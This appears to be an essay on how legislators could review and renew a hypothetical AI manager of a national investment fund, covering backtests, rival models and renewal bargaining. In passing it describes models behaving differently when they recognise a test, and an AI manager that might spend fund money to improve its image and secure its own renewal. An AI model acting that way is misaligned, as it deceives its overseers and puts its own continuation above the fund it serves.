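The invented fund would need both kinds of review, and the strategy review should come first. If returns were disappointing because legislators chose a poor benchmark, replacing the AI manager would not improve them. If the strategy review were finished about a year before the renewal vote, voters could see how much of the fund's returns came from the legislators' decisions and how much from the manager's.

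## What a renewal review can learn about an AI manager

Every review of Norway's oil fund has judged the same institution, Norges Bank, which answered for the whole record even as people left and strategies changed. An AI fund manager may not last long enough to have a record of its own, because the system voters first approved could be replaced several times before the vote in year five.

### What the vote renews

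A vote could approve one particular trained model, a contract under which the developer could supply whatever model it currently sells, or the model's investment instructions. It could also approve only the mandate and leave officials to choose everything else.

Developers now replace models within months. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six large language models as stock traders. Three were trained on text from 2026, so they can't have been in use when the year began. The training text for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ends in July 2025, and the training text for Haiku 5.5 ends eleven months later, in June 2026. Wang was testing Haiku 5.5 by November, so Anthropic must have released it between those two months. If eleven months is a typical gap between successive models, a five-year approval would cover at least five managers.

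A new model can invest quite differently on the same instructions. Wang's standard prompt described the task without suggesting a trading style. He measured each portfolio's beta, or how much it moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 falls about 5 per cent when the market falls 10 per cent. In a simulation of most of 2026, Haiku 4.5's portfolio had a beta of 0.59 and Haiku 5.5's had a beta of 0.23. The newer model also had the lower beta in simulations of 2020 and 2022, though these figures come from one run per model and period.

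Changing an AI manager's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Adding one rule, to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets, cut the share of money that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The same edit can also have opposite effects on two models. When Wang removed the news headlines from the prompt, Luna's share in stocks rose by 13.9 points, while that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 6.4 points.

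### Renewal by date or by change of model

If authority runs to a fixed date, voters know when they will decide, but they approve models that don't exist yet. The alternative is to end the authority whenever the model changes materially, as a mutual fund adviser's contract ends when another firm takes it over.

Given the dates above, that rule could require a vote every year or so, and each vote would be another occasion for bargaining. The rule would also give the developer some control over when votes happen. A developer could release an upgrade to bring the vote forward when recent returns were good, or put it off when they were poor by keeping an outdated model running and even leaving a known fault unfixed.

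Comparing how the old and new versions behave would be a better test of whether a change is material than comparing their version numbers. A reviewer would run each version several times on the same inputs and measure how far their holdings differ. Even identical models vary between runs, so the differences among the old version's runs would serve as a baseline. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in a random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details of the run, ended 5.2 percentage points of return apart on average. The change is material if the new version differs from the old one by much more than the old version's runs differ from one another.

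Reviewers should compare each new version with the version voters approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, ten small changes could add up to a different manager without any one of them crossing the limit. Even this test would miss a version that behaves the same on familiar inputs but differently in a new kind of crisis. A workable compromise would be to put the mandate and contract to a vote on fixed dates and have an expert board approve material model changes in between.

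### Realised returns

Returns over one term are weak evidence of skill, although voters will hear about them first. A manager as good as Norway's would need about 23 years to pass the usual statistical test for skill, and replacing the model each year would split even a long record among several managers.

Wang's results illustrate how little one year can show. He calculated each run's alpha, which is its return minus what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. The typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to be about 14 points to be significantly above zero. None of the 91 runs passed that test. The portfolios held at most ten stocks, which makes their returns far noisier than a national fund's, but a fund that stays close to its benchmark also has much less to gain from skill.

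A manager's market exposure can also make its returns look like skill. In the simulation of 2022, all six models lost less on average than the American market, which fell 18.6 per cent, because they kept more than half of their money out of stocks. The same low exposure held them back in the rising market of 2026, when no model averaged more than 8.1 per cent and the market returned 12.1 per cent. Reviewers can measure such exposure much more reliably than skill, and can then ask whether the mandate called for it.

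### Replays of markets that the model has read about

A backtest feeds a model past prices and news one day at a time and records what it would have bought and sold. It could produce decades of results before the first renewal. But a language model's training data may already include what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling after a government loan. A model trained on later news may "predict" the rise because it has learned the headline and the outcome together.

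Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured how much this could inflate results. They ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and compared their performance in six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The market rose by just over 13 per cent in both periods, but total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the later one. Sharpe ratios, which measure return above cash relative to volatility, fell by 51 to 62 per cent. In a separate quiz about markets in 2022 and 2023, leading models scored 85 to 93 per cent, depending on the type of question.

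*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared the same two periods using five technology stocks. Three ordinary models beat a strategy of holding the stocks by 14 to 21 points in 2021, but that advantage fell by 15 to 22 points in 2024. Models whose knowledge stopped in January 2020 did about as well in both periods. However, a simple rule of buying recent losers, which has no memory, also did 10.8 points worse in the second period, so some of the ordinary models' decline may reflect a change in the market. Because both studies used the same pair of periods, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different ones.

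A model's knowledge of past markets does not always raise its profits when those markets are replayed. Given no data, Luna ranked how stocks had moved in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69 to the truth, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. Yet Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the companies' real names. How much this knowledge inflates results seems to depend on the model and the task, so reviewers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

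To keep later events out of a model's memory, *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model on text up to each date. Versions that had also learned from later text achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.65, compared with 3.20 for those that had not. A replay with the date-limited models is fair, but it tests a different model from the one that manages the fund.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, keep the original model and run it twice at each step. One run uses the financial data, while the other uses a prompt designed to bring out what the model has memorised. They subtract some of the second run's influence from the first, and subtract more on dates where the model seems unusually confident about what happened. For one model, this cut the average replayed return by 67.1 per cent. Across eleven models, the correlation between rankings in replays of 2010 to 2020 and rankings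 in 2025 rose from 0.779 to 0.846. Uncorrected replays therefore already put the models in roughly the right order, so they may help a government choose between models even if the returns they show are far too high.

The same researchers warn that long replays mislead evaluators, while the period after a model's cutoff is too short for firm conclusions. In November 2026, Haiku 5.5 had only about five months of data after its cutoff. Models may also know little about the last months before their official cutoffs, according to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), so reviewers who rely on those dates may discard some usable months. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test on a clean period, March to July 2025, in which most AI trading agents failed to beat buying and holding stocks.

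Mistakes in a replay can also let a manager trade on information that was not yet available. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. It appeared to earn 0.32 per cent a trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067 per cent a trade when he released each headline at the minute it came out and traded at the next opening. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published. Wang also planted errors like this to see whether his benchmark's automatic check would catch them. In the 2026 replays, the check missed every error that revealed information less than a day early until he moved the check to the days on which the models made decisions. Reviewers who receive a replay from a developer should plant errors of their own.

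Some models act differently when they recognise a test. A replay of the March 2020 crash is easy to recognise, and the date of a scheduled review is known years ahead. Reviewers should therefore rely more on ordinary decisions from the whole term, made on days picked at random after they have passed. They can also compare the manager's conduct in replays with its conduct with real money in similar markets. If it is cautious only in the replays, they are weak evidence of what it will do next.

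### Rivals with paper portfolios

A rival model can run a paper portfolio, which records trades without making them, alongside the real manager. Both face the same markets, and neither has information about future events. But this test cannot be run on past dates, so a model released in year four cannot be compared with the manager this way for year one.

Even when rivals run alongside the manager, luck can hide which is better. Suppose the manager and a rival each have a tracking error of 0.4 percentage points, close to Norway's, and the rival is truly better by 0.2 points a year. If their active returns are uncorrelated, the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57 points. The gap would then take about (1.96 × 0.57 ÷ 0.2)² years, or 31, to become statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if the two hold similar portfolios and their active returns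 have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.18 points, and the test would take about three years. A parallel run is therefore most useful for comparing the current manager with a similar one, such as its proposed replacement.

Computers can also run many copies of a rival cheaply. Averaging 25 independent runs would cut the effect of random variation between runs to a fifth, though all 25 would still face the same market.

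A developer could abuse this by entering many rivals and publicising the winner. If 20 rivals have no skill and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The renewing body should fix the list of rivals in advance and publish all their results. Paper trades also don't move market prices, whereas a fund of 10,000 billion would push prices up as it bought. Reviewers would have to estimate that cost and deduct it from the rivals' returns.

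### Records of decisions and reasons

Individual decisions provide far more evidence than a single yearly return. Wang's 91 runs contained 9,101 purchases and sales, about 100 per run. He compared every decision with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the models' runs averaged the 54th. The stocks that the models sold beat the market by 0.32 per cent over the next five days, so the models tended to sell too early. A reviewer could ask a developer to correct a habit like that without settling whether the manager has skill overall.

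Good records can prove what a manager did. Wang's benchmark saves the model's replies, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the data. Rerunning the saved replies reproduced every trade in the study.

The reasons a model gives for its trades are less reliable. In Wang's tests of two models, 29 per cent of decisions cited news as the reason, but hiding the headlines made the decisions no worse. The models sold a stock they held 31.4 per cent of the time when they could read bad news about it, and 31.2 per cent of the time when Wang hid that news. In the second case, they were apparently reacting to prices. A model that cited the headline as its reason for selling would probably have sold without it.

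Reviewers can repeat this experiment on the real manager's decisions. They can restore the inputs from a given day, remove the reason the manager gave, and have it decide again several times. If it usually makes the same trade, the stated reason was not necessary. Nobody can do this with a human fund manager, who remembers the day and what followed.

The experiment also avoids the problem with long replays if reviewers use the version that made the original decision. That version finished training before the decision, so it cannot have read about the outcome. The developer would have to keep every retired version usable, without updating it, until the review was over.

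### AI at Norges Bank and the reports about it

Norway's fund already shows how AI can spread through an investment manager while people remain responsible. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, uses AI models to research companies, test investment arguments, predict changes in the benchmark and generate signals for investment decisions. By the end of 2025, a tool that analyses portfolio managers' past choices, partly with machine learning, supported 159 equity portfolios. The bank has built its first AI agents, and in its plan for 2026 to 2028, Norges Bank Investment Management promises "digital colleagues" for routine tasks. It says technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it".

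In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026), the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, says other firms have automated investment decisions, but "We're not doing that." About 98 per cent of the fund's transactions are fully automated, but executing an order automatically is different from deciding to place it.

Under the finance ministry, Norges Bank's Executive Board sets limits for the chief executive, who delegates to directors, who give narrower mandates to the managers below them. The bank had 292 of these mandates in September 2025, 118 of them with outside firms, and each had its own benchmark and risk limits. A portfolio manager who acts on an AI signal still answers for the result. A government considering an AI manager could start by giving it one small mandate of this kind, so that its mistakes would lose little money and its record would be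 separate from those of other managers.

The bank also writes much of what politicians read about its use of AI. Tangen (2026) reported a productivity gain of more than 20 per cent in a speech to a parliamentary committee, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, based on a survey of employees about their own use of AI. He also said that measures including AI had cut trading costs by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion kroner. The bank's report on the same three years puts the saving at 5.8 billion and attributes part of it to better market conditions. In a letter to the ministry in late 2025, the bank estimated that its trading tools kept costs 15 to 20 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

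The estimate in the letter is the most useful to a reviewer because it is meant to isolate the effect of the tools. A committee that relied only on the speech would have heard a larger number. Nothing suggests that Tangen meant to mislead anyone, and in the same speech he told members that the fund had trailed its benchmark for three years in a row. But managers choose which true figures to present, and an AI manager's developer would do the same.

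Outside checks help a renewal review. CEM Benchmarking, for example, compares the fund's costs with those of other large funds in a yearly report for the ministry. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible artificial intelligence*, which gives guidance to the companies the fund invests in, also calls for AI systems to be "independently verified and regularly audited over time".

The invented fund should meet the same standard. The renewing body could hire its own auditors and give them direct access to the manager's records. The developer could comment on their report but not edit it. Auditors would probably need AI to read millions of decisions, and they should not rely on a model from the developer they are auditing.

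### Who gains from renewal

One argument for an AI manager is that it has no career to protect. Human managers may copy other investors for fear of being fired if they are wrong alone. Norges Bank Investment Management plans to build a culture where people "feel safe to go against the crowd", which suggests this fear is real. An AI system has no salary or next employer, so it might seem to have no reason to hide a bad year.

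A system pursuing a goal may have a reason to stay in place even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose the invented fund's manager aims to maximise the fund's value and expects to earn 0.2 percentage points a year more than its replacement. Over five years, that difference is worth about 100 billion. The manager would therefore estimate that wasting 1 billion of the fund's money to improve its own image would pay off if that raised its chance of renewal by more than one percentage point.

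How much this matters depends on the system. Wang's trading agents answered one prompt a week, so they had little opportunity to plan for their own survival, while a system that makes plans over several years has much more. A system with a narrower goal, such as following the mandate only while its authority lasts, would have much less incentive to plan for its survival. But reviewers cannot tell from the instructions alone which goal a model actually pursues.

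The developer's interest in renewal is much plainer. Norges Bank Investment Management's internal costs were 0.023 per cent of assets in 2025. At that rate, the developer of the invented fund's manager would collect 2.3 billion a year, or 11.5 billion over a term, not counting the advertising value of running a national fund. The developer would also build the model and decide when to upgrade it, knowing the date of the vote. Like Nicholas Biddle when he cut the Second Bank's lending, it could usually give a prudent reason for what it did before the vote. Reviewers should therefore watch the developer at least as closely as the model, which they can do without a theory of what AI systems want.

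### Old authority and new uses

A review should also examine what the manager has been using its authority for. In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) argue that debates about delegation in the United States focus on how much power Congress gives agencies and neglect how long ago Congress gave it. Congress passes a broad law and then rarely updates it. When new problems arise, agencies stretch the old wording to cover them, and may take actions that the original Congress never imagined or that the current one would reject. Adler and Walker want Congress to return to reauthorizing such laws regularly, sometimes with sunset clauses to make sure that it acts. They accept that compulsory renewal may do more harm than good in some fields.

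Norway's fund could drift in this way. The bank expects to let AI agents make some decisions, and it might treat that as a change in its working methods. Parliament might then never vote on it, even though the politicians who first delegated the fund to the bank presumably had human managers in mind.

Shareholder votes could give an AI manager even more unexpected power. Between 2023 and 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management voted on 334,302 proposals at companies' shareholder meetings, or about 111,000 a year. It cites research suggesting that other shareholders follow its votes when it publishes them in advance. A legislature that gave an AI manager the fund's voting rights as a routine part of ownership could find five years later that the system was influencing company boards around the world, an effect it could not have seen in the fund's returns.

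Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies, for ways to oversee a decision-maker with more expertise than its overseer. He writes about using AI to help govern AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but most of it also applies to a fund. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A fund's mandate could likewise set a clear goal and risk limit while reserving some decisions for people, such as whether to sell every investment in a particular country.

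Courts often cannot judge whether an agency made the best technical decision, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification made up afterwards. Caputo would apply the same test to AI systems. He suggests that studying a model's internal workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes before answering, might eventually give a better guarantee of true reasons than courts get from human officials. Wang's results on news are a reason for caution about written explanations, but reviewers can at least test them by experiment.

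Caputo also wants the public to take part, because agencies that must hear from the people they affect learn things they would otherwise miss. Before a renewal, the reviewers could publish their evidence and invite comments from citizens, rival developers and companies the fund invests in. Rival developers would have an interest in criticising the manager, but they would also be among the few outsiders able to spot a replay that makes it look better than it is.

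## What can be demanded in return for renewing an AI manager

A party that can block renewal may demand something for its votes even if a review finds that the AI manager has done well. How much it can get depends mainly on what happens to the fund if the parties don't agree in time, which the designers of a sunset clause can choose years in advance.

### A vote against a fixed fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the basic reasoning for local votes on public spending. Officials propose one budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. The officials want to spend as much as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

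Suppose the voter who decides the result would ideally spend 100 on schools, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback, the budget that applies when a proposal is rejected, is zero, this voter will accept any budget up to 200. With a fallback of 60 the limit is 140, and with a fallback of 100 officials cannot get more than 100. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more officials can obtain, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Residents may therefore be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them.

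Romer and Rosenthal thought sunset laws could have the same effect. Congress was considering a bill that would make federal programmes seek new authority every five years. If most members wanted a programme to continue, they might approve a larger budget to avoid leaving it with none, especially if committees were too busy to examine the agency's request. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that a fallback budget above zero would control spending better, though they accepted that this went beyond their formal model.

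A later change in Oregon's school districts tested this. Before 1987, a district's fallback budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

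Ministers who draft the renewal bill for the invented fund could be in the same position as those officials. They could offer to renew the AI manager's authority only with a looser risk limit, and legislators who feared a lapse might accept. But a party the ministers rely on to pass the bill could also demand something in return for its votes. Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves out such bargaining.

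### The price of agreement

Let M be the cost of a lapse to the majority that wants renewal, and V the cost to a veto-holder. Both include political costs, such as blame for a missed dividend, expressed in money. If the majority makes a concession worth x, it avoids M but gives up x, so agreement is worth M − x to it. The veto-holder avoids V and also receives x, so agreement is worth V + x. If they split the gain equally, then:

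M − x = V + x, so x = (M − V)/2

The side with less to lose from a lapse receives the concession, which depends on the gap between the two sides' costs. The table applies the formula to two lapse outcomes for the invented fund, using assumed costs in billions of local currency.

| Lapse outcome | M (assumed) | V (assumed) | Concession | Combined loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and dividends stop | 100 | 40 | 30 | 140 |
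| The fund moves to its benchmark and dividends continue | 20 | 8 | 6 | 28 |

In the milder case, the majority's 20 billion is what the fund would forgo in a year if the AI manager had been beating its benchmark by 0.2 percentage points. The veto-holder expects a smaller loss because it thinks less of the manager. Moving to the benchmark cuts the concession from 30 billion to 6 billion, although neither side's opinion of the manager has changed.

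The milder outcome also makes the majority's threat to refuse renewal of a bad manager more believable. Suppose the majority expects the AI manager to earn 0.1 percentage points a year less than a replacement, a loss of 50 billion over a five-year term. It will still renew the manager if a lapse would stop trading and dividends at a cost of 100 billion, but it will refuse if a lapse would cost only 20 billion. The developer can work this out too, so it has reason to fear the vote only under the milder outcome.

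Oh (2015) argues in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* that the effects of a temporary law depend on whether well-informed people expect its renewal. For example, Congress extended the American tax credit for research ten times before making it permanent in 2015. Chang (2018), in *Nothing is Certain Except Death and Taxes*, studied the share prices of firms that claimed the credit and concluded that investors had anticipated the extensions. The developer of an AI manager would have little reason to improve its service or cut its fee if it were equally sure of renewal.

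### Objections to a mild lapse

If a lapse does little harm, legislators may neglect the vote, and a good manager would then lose its authority without anyone having decided against it. The harm would also grow the longer the lapse lasted. If a year on the benchmark costs the majority 20 billion, five years would cost 100 billion, as much as the assumed cost of stopping trading and dividends.

A harsher lapse would not reliably solve this problem. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes how Congress twice tried to force itself to reduce the deficit by threatening automatic spending cuts. The cuts in a 1985 law were so severe that members used budget gimmicks and moved the targets to avoid them. A 2011 law threatened $1.2 trillion of cuts to encourage a broader deal, but members did not reach one, and the cuts began in March 2013 and became the new status quo. Kysar considers it nearly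 impossible to choose a penalty harsh enough to prompt action but not so harsh that legislators evade it.

A better remedy for neglect is to hold a recorded vote on renewal automatically on a fixed day, so that party leaders don't have to schedule it. Legislators could still vote no, but they could not let the manager's authority lapse by doing nothing. If the law also let them restore that authority later, an accidental lapse need not last long.

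A veto-holder who wants the authority to lapse is a more serious problem. When the American assault weapons ban expired in 2004, 68 per cent of the public supported renewing it, according to CBS News, but Republican leaders in the House said they did not have the votes to renew it. Opponents did not need to bargain, because the ban would expire if Congress did nothing.

Suppose a party in the invented country would value an end to AI management at 30 billion. If a lapse would stop trading and dividends, it would still cost that party a net 10 billion (40 − 30), and the majority could buy the party's agreement for 45 billion. If the fund would instead move to its benchmark, the party would gain 22 billion from a lapse and the majority would lose only 20 billion, so no concession would satisfy both and the manager would lose its authority.

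If a lapse has mild consequences, a determined minority can therefore remove a manager that most people want. Making the consequences harsh would only force the majority to make large concessions to keep the manager, and it would also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Giving fewer parties a veto would be better, for example by letting a simple majority in one chamber renew the authority.

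The equal split is an assumption, and bargaining skill or patience could change it. But the milder outcome also narrows the range of possible results. If a lapse stopped trading and dividends, the veto-holder could receive as much as 100 billion by taking the whole gain from agreement, or have to concede as much as 40 billion if the majority took it. If the fund moved to its benchmark instead, the veto-holder could receive at most 20 billion or concede at most 8 billion.

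A lapse that is milder for only one side could increase the concession. Suppose a lapse stopped trading but the law kept dividends flowing in the veto-holder's home region. If V fell from 40 billion to zero and M fell only from 100 billion to 90 billion, the concession would rise from 30 billion to 45 billion. A lapse should therefore treat all citizens alike.

### When the developer pays

The developer also loses from a lapse and, like the Bank of England, may pay to prevent one. If half of the 11.5 billion it could collect over a term were profit, it could afford to spend up to about 5.8 billion to win renewal. That would cover less than a fifth of the 30 billion concession in the harsher case, but almost all of the 6 billion concession in the milder one.

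A mild lapse therefore reduces what everyone, including the developer, must give up to secure renewal. Without bribing anyone, the developer could promise to build a data centre in the veto-holder's region, or offer the government a large sum at the start of the new term. The current government would spend that money, while later citizens would live with the manager it had renewed.

The law could instead let the developer offer only a lower fee and require it to publish the offer before the vote. The fund would then save money throughout the term, and rival developers could try to beat the offer.

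A developer's leverage may also grow with each renewal. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces how a large public subsidy, introduced as a local fix for a temporary problem, grew larger and broader until it was extremely hard to repeal. If other parts of the invented country's government came to rely on the manager's software, each term would make it harder to let the manager's authority lapse. Reviewers should estimate how difficult a lapse would be before every vote, and the developer should have to help prepare the fallback.

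Renewal can also make the developer disclose useful information. In *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, Frank Fagan models a legislature's dealings with a lobby, using a 2002 American law on terrorism insurance as the running example. He finds that a temporary law can lead the lobby to reveal information that helps legislators decide on later extensions. A lobby with a permanent law has less to gain from answering their questions.

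For the fund, this effect depends on a believable threat to refuse renewal. Another advantage of a mild lapse is that it makes this threat more believable. But a developer will volunteer good news more readily than bad, so the law should list the costs, errors and model changes that the developer must report each year, and use the renewal vote to obtain explanations.

### Today's terms as tomorrow's fallback

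A lapse could leave the previous mandate in force instead of moving the fund to a benchmark, but Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give a reason to avoid this. In their basic model, two parties repeatedly choose between two policies, and changing circumstances affect what each party wants. The existing policy continues unless both agree to change it. Each party therefore considers both how well a policy suits it now and how good a fallback that policy would be in later disputes.

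Suppose markets crash, and both parties think the AI manager should temporarily take more risk. A cautious party expects to gain 5 billion from the change this year. It also expects to lose 3 billion in each of the next four years if the other party then blocks a return to the old risk limit. The net loss would be 7 billion, so it votes no. If the change expired after a year, the cautious party would keep the 5 billion gain and vote yes.

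The parties in the model disagree more often than they would with a fixed fallback. In the version published six years later, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that if the parties care enough about the future, they may never agree, even when their preferences are very similar. An automatic sunset that always restores the same policy keeps the fallback fixed, which removes this reason to disagree.

The 2010 version shows that such a sunset usually raises the parties' combined welfare if the fallback is well chosen and their preferences meet certain conditions. It doesn't always do so, because when the last agreement becomes the next fallback, a party sometimes gives way on a decision that matters more to its opponent, and a fixed fallback loses that benefit.

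This work supports using the same benchmark portfolio as the fallback at every renewal and setting an end date for emergency changes to the mandate. It does not cover demands for a railway, because the parties in its model cannot trade favours on other subjects.

Dziuda and Loeper also find that requiring a larger majority increases disagreement when agreements carry over. More members must consent, and those with decisive votes become more concerned with protecting their future position. *Dynamic pivotal politics* (2018) likewise finds that this polarisation grows as the rules require more consensus. A fixed fallback would remove the added concern about future position, but more members would still have to consent.

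In a chamber of 100 members, for example, a simple majority needs the support of the 51st most favourable member, while a two-thirds rule needs that of the 67th. The 67th will probably think less of the manager, lose less from a lapse and demand more. Having several separate veto-holders would also increase the total the majority has to concede. If the majority and three veto-holders split the gain equally, and each veto-holder's lapse cost is 8 billion, each of the four would receive (20 − 8)/4, or 3 billion. The majority would then concede 9 billion in total, compared with 6 billion to a single veto-holder.

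### Rules for the renewal vote

Designers could also change how the vote takes place. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below assume that the fund moves to its benchmark after a lapse, with M at 20 billion, V at 8 billion and a concession of 6 billion.

The terms for renewing an AI manager can include a ban on attaching other matters to the renewal. Legislators often combine renewals with unrelated bills. *How Legislating to the Score Makes Tax Policy Worse* (National Taxpayers Union, 2019) describes expiring American tax breaks that had too little support to be included in a major tax reform and were waiting for a larger bill that Congress had to pass. A renewal can also fail because the bill it is attached to fails. In March 2004 the Senate voted to add an extension of the assault weapons ban to a bill on lawsuits against the gun industry (NRA-ILA, *Roll Call Vote On Feinstein Amendment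 ("Assault Weapons" Ban Extension)*, 2004), and the extension failed when the larger bill did.

A ban would leave M and V unchanged, so the veto-holder would keep its leverage. But it would have to trust the majority to deliver the railway in a later bill. If it saw only an even chance of that, the promise of a railway worth 6 billion would be worth 3 billion to it. It might then ask for something within the permitted subject, such as a domestic investment quota, which could hurt the fund more than a railway would. The bill should therefore contain only the renewal and any changes to the mandate that the independent reviewers have recommended. Legislators could still correct faults shown by the manager's record.

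The ban is hard to enforce if it is only a rule of the legislature. Kysar points out that American courts generally leave such rules to Congress, and a simple majority in one house can change them. Iowa's constitution has a rule, enforceable in court, that limits each law to one subject. According to Bleeding Heartland's *Article III, Section 29*, the state's supreme court looks at a law's text, rather than how legislators passed it, to decide whether it breaks the rule. A similar rule could be enforced against a railway in the renewal bill, but not against a private promise to build one later.

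**Dates away from elections.** *Guns and Votes* examines gun legislation in the US Senate, where a third of members face election every two years. Senators were more likely to vote against gun control when their own re-election was near. The researchers explain this by arguing that a minority with strong views can matter more to a candidate than a majority that cares little about the issue. A small group that wanted the invented fund to favour one industry might have the same advantage.

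An election could also widen the gap between M and V, because the government might fear a lapse more while the opposition might welcome the embarrassment. If M rose to 26 billion and V fell to 2 billion, the concession would double to 12 billion. However, fewer citizens may notice a vote held on a quieter date. A date near the middle of a parliament, with the reviewers' findings published well beforehand, seems the best compromise.

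**Renewing parts of the mandate in different years** would not save money even if the parts were fully independent. Two equal halves would each have an M of 10 billion and a V of 4 billion, so the majority would concede 3 billion twice. If the parts depended on one another, the total could be much higher. Suppose the manager needed authority over all five of shares, bonds, currencies, property and cash to work at all, and one of these came up for renewal each year. Every vote would then put the whole arrangement at risk, and five concessions of 6 billion would total 30 billion over a term.

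Staggered votes would let legislators examine each part more closely, but the reviewers can do that without an expiry date. The manager's authority to invest should therefore expire as a whole. Legislators could still change the dividend or the ethical rules at other times.

One automatic six-month extension would help if the parties were close to agreement but had run out of time. If it cut the chance of talks failing for this reason from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the expected combined loss would fall from 2.8 billion to about 0.6 billion. If a lapse stopped trading and dividends, the expected loss would fall from 14 billion to 2.8 billion, so the extension matters more when a lapse does more damage.

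The extension would not reduce the concession, because negotiators would treat the later date as the real deadline. It should start without a vote, because if legislators had to approve it, as Congress does with short-term extensions of surveillance powers, a veto-holder could demand a concession for that too. Six months on the benchmark would cost half as much as a year, so the concession for avoiding it would be 3 billion. Two such extensions would cost as much as a full renewal and still leave the renewal undecided. The law should allow only one extension and bar the manager from making new long-term commitments during it.

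The strongest argument for early renewal is that a veto-holder can demand very little. If a vote fails in year two of a five-year term, the manager carries on and the parties have three more years to agree, so M and V in the formula are close to zero. The 1927 decision to make the Federal Reserve's charter permanent had this advantage.

But early renewal does not reduce what the developer would pay for another term. An early deal like those Parliament made with the Bank of England would still tempt a government short of money, and other parties would have little leverage to stop it. Allowing a renewal vote only in the final year would prevent such a deal, if a constitution protected the rule.

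Waiting until near the deadline to decide on renewal would give the veto-holder more leverage. If a lapse would move the fund to its benchmark, that leverage is worth 6 billion, which may be acceptable in return for deciding with nearly a full term's evidence. If a lapse would stop trading and dividends, the leverage is worth 30 billion, and early renewal becomes much harder to resist. A limit on early renewal is therefore much easier to defend if the law also keeps the consequences of a lapse mild.
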